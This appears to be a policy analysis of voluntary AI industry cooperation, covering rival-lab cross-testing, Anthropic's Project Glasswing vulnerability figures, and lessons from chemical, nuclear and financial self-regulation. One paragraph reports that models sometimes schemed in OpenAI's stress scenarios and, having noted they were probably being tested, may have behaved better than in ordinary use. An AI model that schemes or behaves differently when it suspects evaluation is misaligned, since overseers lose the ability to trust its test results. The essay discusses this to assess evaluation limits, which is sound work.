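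OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as formal contracts and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests some possible reasons: a tester learns where a rival's model fails, which is normally a trade secret, and could use the model's answers for distillation.

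Liability may also put companies off cross-testing. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, said that if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company never receive the warning. The same risk gives the public a reason to want cross-testing, because a written warning from a competent rival is expensive to ignore. The argument applies less strongly to the 2026 deal, which covered only models already on sale.

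Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. This is probably right for unreleased models, but in the 2025 exercise companies tested one another's models voluntarily, when no launch depended on the result.

The idea still has prominent supporters. Musk proposed in July 2026 that rival companies review the most advanced models before release and that the government step in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic, so it would benefit if the two companies vouched for each other.

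The companies' more recent plans rely on other testers. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is meant to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). In December, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) don't include testing one another's models.

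### What a single voluntary round can show

The 2025 round showed that two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, can test each other's released models and publish the faults they find in both. But they were the only two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members to take part, and a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The round therefore provides little evidence about the other four members, or about how OpenAI and Anthropic would behave if a rival found a dangerous fault a week before a launch.

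A single round of tests also can't show a trend. If Anthropic had repeated its misuse tests on OpenAI's next models, outsiders could have seen whether they were less likely to help simulated terrorists. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had improved significantly in this area, but cross-testing is supposed to check the claims developers make about their own products.

Even within the round, a perfect score doesn't show that a model never schemes. OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming scenarios 100 times and counted the scenarios in which a model never schemed. A model that schemes in 3% of runs has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 runs without scheming. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, so they may have behaved better than they would in ordinary use. But OpenAI designed the scenarios to be unusually stressful, so a high rate of scheming in them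 doesn't imply a high rate in ordinary use.

### Designing a scheme that can be repeated

When only two companies test each other, each can punish the other for a harsh report. Three or more companies can avoid direct retaliation by testing in a circle, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and by drawing the order by lot each year. Having two companies test each model independently would also help, because a lenient tester would stand out if the other found serious faults.

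For the main tests, the companies should agree on the questions, the number of runs, the scoring rules and each model's settings before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient test later. Each developer could check that the format suits its model without seeing the questions, which it might otherwise train on. Tests fixed in advance will miss faults that nobody thought to look for, so testers also need some time to explore freely. They should report their exploratory findings separately, since those can't support a fair ranking.

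A neutral third party should hold the questions and the models' answers. The 2026 draft's promise not to keep the other company's data would have eased fears of copying, but it could also have prevented anyone from checking the scores later. A third party could keep the answers away from the tester's product teams, let an auditor regrade a sample, and limit how many answers the tester collects. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used roughly 1,200 prompts per model, while the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported involved millions of exchanges, so useful tests can be far too small for copying on that scale.

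The third party could go further and run the tests itself. A rival would write the questions, and the third party would put them to an unreleased model and send back only what the rival needs to judge the result. The rival would contribute its skill without getting access to the model. The rival might still learn roughly how capable the model is and that a launch is near, so the report it receives should leave out capability scores and dates. OpenAI's conclusion from 2025 supports giving outsiders such a role. The company found that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier, and named the American and British government institutes among those who could help.

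Before testing begins, the companies should commit to publishing the results on a fixed date, and the company under test should have no veto. That company should have time to fix dangerous faults before publication and space in the report to reply. The report should give failure rates for each model but withhold the prompts that caused the failures. If a company withdraws during testing, the third party should disclose the withdrawal and publish any results it already has. Otherwise a company could wait for the early scores and leave if they were bad.

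## Finding and fixing software flaws together

In Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its most capable models to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic has published many figures about its initiative, and outsiders have been able to check some of them.

### One company at the centre

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, lists partners including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which all compete with Anthropic in AI, as well as Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public until it had better safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also offered access to more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and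 $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Glasswing is a hub in which one company supplies the model, chooses the members and sets the conditions. The Forum's exchange is closer to a pact among equals, in which each member depends on what the others contribute. Free riding does less damage in a hub like Glasswing, because a partner that scans its own code and tells nobody still ends up with safer software for itself and its customers. A hub is also quicker to start, because the members don't have to agree on terms.

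The drawback is that every partner depends on Anthropic. If Anthropic has to withdraw a model, as the US government forced it to do with Mythos 5 in June, every partner can lose the tool at once. Anthropic's choice of partners also affects competition, since a security firm with early access could offer customers a service that its rivals couldn't. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because partners pay for the model once they use up their credits, and Anthropic sells a separate product that scans companies' code.

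In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

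Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements they had requested. Anthropic later relaxed the agreements so partners could share findings with other companies and the public (Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*).

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions. The merged programme has three tiers of access. Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Glasswing's members moved to the least restricted tier, for which Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. When Glasswing launched six months earlier, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term, but after the merger it was still deciding who got access, with the government's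 help at the top tier.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies applicants' identities and gives approved defenders more freedom to use its models for security work. OpenAI has also tested a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. Anthropic's move to tiers open to any qualified applicant has made the two programmes more alike.

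### From a suspected flaw to a repaired one

Besides helping its partners, Anthropic uses its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a particular bank.

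A discovery like this begins as a candidate, an unconfirmed report from the model of a suspected flaw. Someone at an outside security firm, or occasionally at Anthropic, then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. If the flaw is real, the software's maintainers receive a private report, then write and release a patch. The flaw may then get a public advisory or an entry in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known software flaws. The wolfSSL flaw is listed there as CVE-2026-5194.

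The figures below show the total for each stage and cover flaws of every severity. They come from the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source work.

| Stage | What Anthropic counts | Total on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Candidates from all its Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked | Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376, of which 6,009 were real |
| Disclosed | Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside check |
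| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Published | Advisories and CVE entries issued | 733 |

Each total isn't simply a subset of the one before it. Most of the disclosed flaws skipped the outside check, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once. The last total is higher than the number of patches because one flaw can have both an advisory and a CVE entry, and maintainers can publish either before they have a fix.

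News coverage could easily misrepresent these figures. Anthropic had found nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, but someone had checked only 17% of them, and 94% of those checked were real. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings, but judging them by that figure is unfair because it includes flaws nobody had reported to them. They had patched 12% of the flaws they knew about.

The most worrying gap in the table is between the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed and the 1,862 that Anthropic had reported through that route. Some of the others were repeats or flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic also acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Until Anthropic reports a flaw, the people who could repair it may not know about it.

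Even a released patch protects only the people who install it, and nobody has published a figure for that final step.

### What 1,752 checks could prove

Anthropic's best-known estimate comes from its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which it published on 22 May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source candidates as high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were real and deserved a high or critical rating. Two rates follow:

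- 1,587 ÷ 1,752 = 90.6% were real.
- 1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4% were real and serious.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates, which gives about 3,870, and said the model was on track to have surfaced "nearly 3,900" serious flaws.

The last step works only if the 4,450 unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. Anthropic didn't describe the 1,752 as a random sample, and according to its dashboard, it prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws. If it also sent the firms its most convincing candidates first, the remainder would contain more false alarms. The table shows how much the total depends on the unchecked candidates.

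| Share of the 4,450 unchecked candidates that are real and serious | Total serious flaws | Share of all 6,202 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,094 | 18% |
| 31%, half the rate among the checked ones | About 2,480 | 40% |
| 62%, the same rate | About 3,870 | 62% |
| All | 5,544 | 89% |

The published figures alone are consistent with any value from 18% to 89%. Neither extreme is plausible, since the firms would have had to pick out every real flaw or every false alarm.

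Random sampling would narrow this range greatly. If the 1,752 candidates had been chosen at random, the true total would very probably lie between about 3,750 and 4,000 flaws. A random sample of only 200 candidates with the same result would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 3,450 to 4,300 flaws. The firms should still spend most of their time on the most dangerous candidates, but Anthropic could reserve about 200 checks for a random sample and base its estimate on those alone.

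A random sample wouldn't correct mistakes by the firms doing the checking. Anthropic engaged those firms, and maintainers often take a different view. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

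The firms agreed with Claude much more often on the November dashboard, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. They confirmed 96% of Claude's high or critical ratings, whereas in May they had confirmed only 69% of those ratings among the flaws they found to be real. The model may have become better at judging severity, but much of the improvement could come from the choice of cases, because the November comparison covers only flaws that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones.

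Evidence since May is mixed on how many of the unchecked candidates are real. The share of checked candidates that proved real has risen from 90.8% to 94.2% as the firms have checked more, which is mildly reassuring. The experience of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, is less reassuring. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, six described low-severity ones and nine still awaited a decision.

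VulnCheck argues that the curl results cast doubt on the 94.2% rate. The evidence is only indirect, because the rate covers findings that outside firms checked, while VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to a service that leaves checking to maintainers. Curl is also a single project that experts have examined for decades, so it may have few serious flaws left. Still, the results are a good reason not to apply the 94.2% rate to the other 31,590 candidates.

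### Why Anthropic held back the details

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but was suspicious of the data because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. His main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no evidence for this in the post, and the withheld data would have helped to test his claim too.

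Anthropic had explained in the May report why it waits to publish flaws. Software companies and researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Publishing earlier would give attackers working methods of breaking into software that users had not yet updated. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that most of the 90-day periods were still running, that its count probably missed some patches released without an advisory, and that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

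These are good reasons to withhold a description of an unpatched flaw, but Anthropic could still have explained how it chose the 1,752 candidates to check. That explanation would have helped outsiders judge its main estimate without helping attackers.

### The public ledger

Anthropic had already put its dashboard online on 22 May, more than two weeks before Schneier's post, with a ledger that lists individual findings. Most entries show only a date and a hash until Anthropic has told the maintainer about the flaw. A hash is a long string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description. Changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. Once the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the one in the ledger.

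The hashes stop Anthropic from quietly changing a finding later, such as by altering the severity that Claude first gave it. They can't show that a flaw is real or that the list is complete. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, so withdrawn findings remain visible.

Copies kept by other people make it easier to detect changes to such a record. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) posted the opening figures to a public mailing list for open-source security the day after the launch. Anyone can now confirm that the dashboard began with 1,596 disclosed flaws, even if Anthropic later changes the page.

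Garrity has checked Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger repeatedly. In June, he found that only 6.9% of the candidate vulnerabilities had reached maintainers, and calculated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also noticed that ten findings were still secret after the 90-day limit, and that Anthropic's disclosure policy gave two different rules for when it would publish after a patch.

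| | May 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Share that had reached maintainers | 6.9% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May figure of 97 patches comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November share of candidates that had reached maintainers is 5,087 divided by 37,966. That share roughly doubled in under six months, even though the number of candidates grew by 65%. But more than 32,000 candidates had still not reached a maintainer.

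The two bottom rows explain much of the argument over Glasswing. VulnCheck used the ledger and reported that maintainers had fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November, while the dashboard showed an increase of 208. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's, explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Only 217 of the 629 flaws counted this way have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's figure is probably more accurate, but Anthropic is responsible for the confusion. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in September.

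VulnCheck also misread the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,650 over the same period, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that it had itself listed twice. Duplicates made up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably include many repeats as well. Garrity had better evidence of delay in September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

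VulnCheck also objects that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVE entries it credits to Anthropic. This has little bearing on whether Glasswing works. A low exploitation rate could mean that the programme is succeeding, because defenders find and patch flaws before attackers learn of them, or that the flaws were of little use to attackers. Todd notes that attackers exploit flaws found with AI about as often as flaws in general.

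### Who does the checking now

Anthropic's own bottleneck is human review. By October it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free if their maintainers ask. It sends the maintainers reports that no person has reviewed, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026).

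This gets warnings to maintainers sooner, and they can decline the service. But it moves the work of weeding out false alarms from a well-funded company to people who are often volunteers. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. The dashboard listed only 3,225 a few weeks later, probably because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates. If so, some maintainers had spent time on the same flaw more than once.

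Who owns the code makes a large difference to how quickly flaws are fixed. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their repairing their own software. Careful checking also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI scanner and double-checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. But it has an interest in comparing itself with larger scanning efforts, and 120 careful reports are much easier to produce than 5,000. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Paying maintainers to review and repair flaws would address the shortage more directly than further scanning.

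### Claims that outsiders can count

Glasswing's open-source figures are unusually good evidence for a joint initiative, mainly because critics could use them against Anthropic. Garrity found the mismatches using only the public record, and KIberblick could then find weaknesses in VulnCheck's analysis the same way. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals and explained why. It had also promised at the launch to report publicly within 90 days, and did so in about half that time.

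Publishing the figures also brought Anthropic harsh headlines. The Frontier Model Forum, which has released no counts from its exchange, has not faced comparable headlines. If journalists and customers punish only the initiatives that publish numbers, companies will publish fewer. An outsider comparing the two should give Anthropic some credit for publishing a bad number.

The largest claim about Glasswing is the hardest to check. In October, Anthropic said partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) led with more than 100,000. The total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched. Outsiders can't see these findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing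 each fix.

Mozilla's much smaller figure is more convincing. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Mozilla reported repairs as well as discoveries, and Firefox's code is public, so other engineers can examine the changes. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact than the number of flaws found. Partners with private code can't offer the same proof, but each could publish how many serious flaws it has found and how many it has fixed, once the patches are out.

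## Binding members to common rules

A common rule changes what companies do only if someone checks whether they follow it and if breaking it leaves them worse off than following it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning had no record by early December 2026, so the best guide to it is the record of other industries in the United States. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers there have tried to police themselves.

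### Responsible Care without inspectors

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies lost public trust too. Canada's chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Its members had to sign up to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and preparing neighbours for emergencies. For more than a decade, members assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalty for those that fell short.

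*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme cut pollution. It compared members with other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, using the annual reports that larger American factories must give the government on their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and allowed for each factory's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

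Emissions were falling across the whole industry at the time, so the association could truthfully say that its members were polluting less. Only a comparison with non-members would show that the programme deserved no credit for the decline. An AI initiative that reports fewer successful jailbreaks of its members' models needs the same comparison, because models may be getting harder to jailbreak across the industry.

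Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of lost progress. The exact figure depends on how well the method works, but neither study found any benefit.

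In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers reached the opposite result for accidents, estimating that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 70%. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, common rules will do more to prevent theft of their models than to stop their agents from harming other people.

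The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. Investors may have been responding to the lower risk of accidents, or just to the programme's existence.

### Why weak entry rules attract the wrong members

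King and Lenox's finding that dirtier companies were more likely to join is an example of adverse selection. Suppose a safety badge is worth 4 to a company with a bad record, which needs the respectability, but only 1 to a company with a good record, which customers already trust. If joining costs each company 2, only the one with the bad record joins.

Now suppose the programme adds inspections and expels members that fail. The bad company would have to spend 6 to pass, while the good one still spends 2. Customers also start to take the badge seriously, so it becomes worth 4 to either company, and only the good company joins.

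Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, found some evidence in programmes run by four trade associations that the threat of expulsion affects which companies join. Responsible Care had attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, while a forestry programme with explicit rules for expelling members had attracted relatively clean companies. Four programmes are too few to prove that the threat of expulsion caused this difference, because the industries differ in many other ways.

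Strict entry rules make a badge more informative, but they leave the worst companies outside, where they can carry on as before. That may be enough for customers, who can avoid a company without a badge. It does much less for those who aren't customers, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory or a hospital that an AI agent attacks. They need the bad company to join and improve, so staying out has to put a company at a disadvantage.

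In the 2000s, the American chemical association made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership and began publishing figures for each company. The studies of pollution described above used earlier data, so they can't show whether these changes helped. Certification covers a company's management system, meaning its procedures for finding and correcting problems. An auditor can confirm that the procedures exist and that staff follow them even if the factory pollutes as much as ever. Someone auditing an AI developer could similarly confirm that it ran all its tests on schedule without asking whether those tests could detect a dangerous model.

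### Why nuclear inspections had force

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) explains why its members took it seriously anyway.

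INPO's main tool was the peer inspection. A team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spent about two weeks at a plant. They watched operators in the control room, followed maintenance crews and compared what they saw with standards that went beyond the legal minimum. They presented their findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who had to say how the company would correct each fault. A new team checked the corrections a year or two later.

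INPO also graded each plant. At a yearly meeting, its president showed the chief executives one another's grades, and few wanted to be at the bottom in front of their peers. Inspectors took good ideas from the plants they visited back to their own.

Peer pressure worked partly because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. The utilities also shared financial risk. They insured their plants through a mutual company they jointly owned, which required INPO membership and took the grades into account when it set premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor's owner must also contribute if an accident at someone else's plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers.

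The industry also had a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine an operator or shut its reactors. Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much this mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO had made much the same criticism before, but the board now had a reason to listen because the shutdown was expensive.

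Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with.

Outsiders learned very little from INPO itself. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, spent years trying to obtain INPO reports that the Commission held. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release such material. INPO argued that plant staff would be less frank if their words could become public. The public could accept this secrecy more easily than similar secrecy from an AI body, because the Commission had its own inspectors at every plant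 and published its own findings.

AI companies would find peer inspection harder to copy than the rest of INPO's methods. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so an inspector from another utility had no use for a plant's commercial secrets. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that could help Google compete.

### FINRA, the model the companies chose

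The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private, industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor dates from the 1930s, when Congress let brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

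FINRA gets most of its money from fees that rise with a member's size and activity. It writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong, so a firm that is expelled has to close most of its business. A chemical company that left Responsible Care, by contrast, could go on making chemicals.

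The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules before they take effect, and it invites public comment on them first. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms and brokers whom FINRA has punished. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

FINRA has still missed some very large frauds. In 2009, a special committee of its board reviewed how it had handled two of them. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's staff received several warnings about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford, whose fraud reached about $7 billion. They didn't pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell under securities law. Much of Bernard Madoff's fraud lay outside FINRA's authority, but the committee found that FINRA's examiners had missed chances to look further. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite detailed tips over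 many years, so a government supervisor won't necessarily catch a self-regulator's mistakes.

Critics also say that FINRA is too lenient with repeat offenders. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. The researchers could measure this because FINRA publishes a database of complaints and penalties against named brokers. Nobody could have done a similar study of INPO's grades.

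### The plan for an AI version

The plan for an AI version began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed a US-led body that would test the most powerful models before their release. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

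Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred something closer to the aviation regulator, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed the Hassabis plan.

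The White House looked interested at first. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. But an executive order to create the body never got past a draft.

Accounts differ on why the order stalled. Stan reports that too few people inside the administration supported it. 李, also summarising The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives could have persuaded officials who already had doubts. All these accounts of private discussions are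 second-hand.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. If so, the lack of oversight may be a temporary stage in the plan.

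Most public information about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI comes from The Information's unnamed sources. The table separates their claims from on-the-record statements.

| Aspect of the plan | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. | OpenAI, on the record |
| Name and launch | The name is tentative. The companies hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. | Unnamed sources |
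| Testing | It would set standards for outside tests of models before release. | Unnamed sources |
| Incidents | It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. | Unnamed sources |
| Auditors | It would certify outside auditors. | Unnamed sources |
| Earlier promises | It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. | Unnamed sources |
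| Running its own tests | The working group had not decided. | Unnamed sources |
| Membership | Undecided. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. | Unnamed sources |
| Enforcement | Nobody has set out any powers. | No public information |

Making earlier promises specific may be the most useful of these functions. A promise to "test thoroughly before release" means little until someone specifies which tests, how long before release and what result would stop the launch. With those details, a journalist or former employee can show that a company broke its promise.

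The main disagreement about testing concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that already tests some models. According to 李, some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the new body to run its own as well. A second tester could catch faults the first misses. But if the two disagreed about a model, its developer could publicise the more favourable result, so the testers would need to agree beforehand on who publishes what.

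Five days after The Information's report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord has no enforcer, and Meta and Nvidia signed it in the same month that reports described their leaders as opponents of a supervised pact. They may have had good reasons to distrust new regulation, but their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept rules with penalties.

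The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The companies had not announced a chief executive or a list of members, though they still had several months to meet their own target. The Accord's six signatories are due to hire external auditors by the end of the year, so they will probably have to choose them before the Authority can certify any.

### Who would write the rules

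An industry can capture its regulator, so that the regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. A body that three companies found, fund and staff would start out dependent on them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere went further, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. Cohere has its own interest because it competes with these companies, but that doesn't make the danger less real.

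Capture could make the rules too weak or too strict. The founders might approve only tests that their own models already pass, or tests so expensive that nobody else can afford them. Someone judging a new rule can check for both problems by finding out which companies had to change anything because of it. If none of the founders did, the rule probably adds little safety. If only their smaller competitors did, the founders should have to explain why.

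A joint body can use the companies' experts without giving the companies control. The companies can argue that it would write bad rules without their knowledge, and INPO's inspectors were good at their job because they had run reactors themselves. But company engineers could draft a test while a board with an independent majority decides whether to adopt it. The founding companies could also pay several years' fees in advance, so that they couldn't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the budget.

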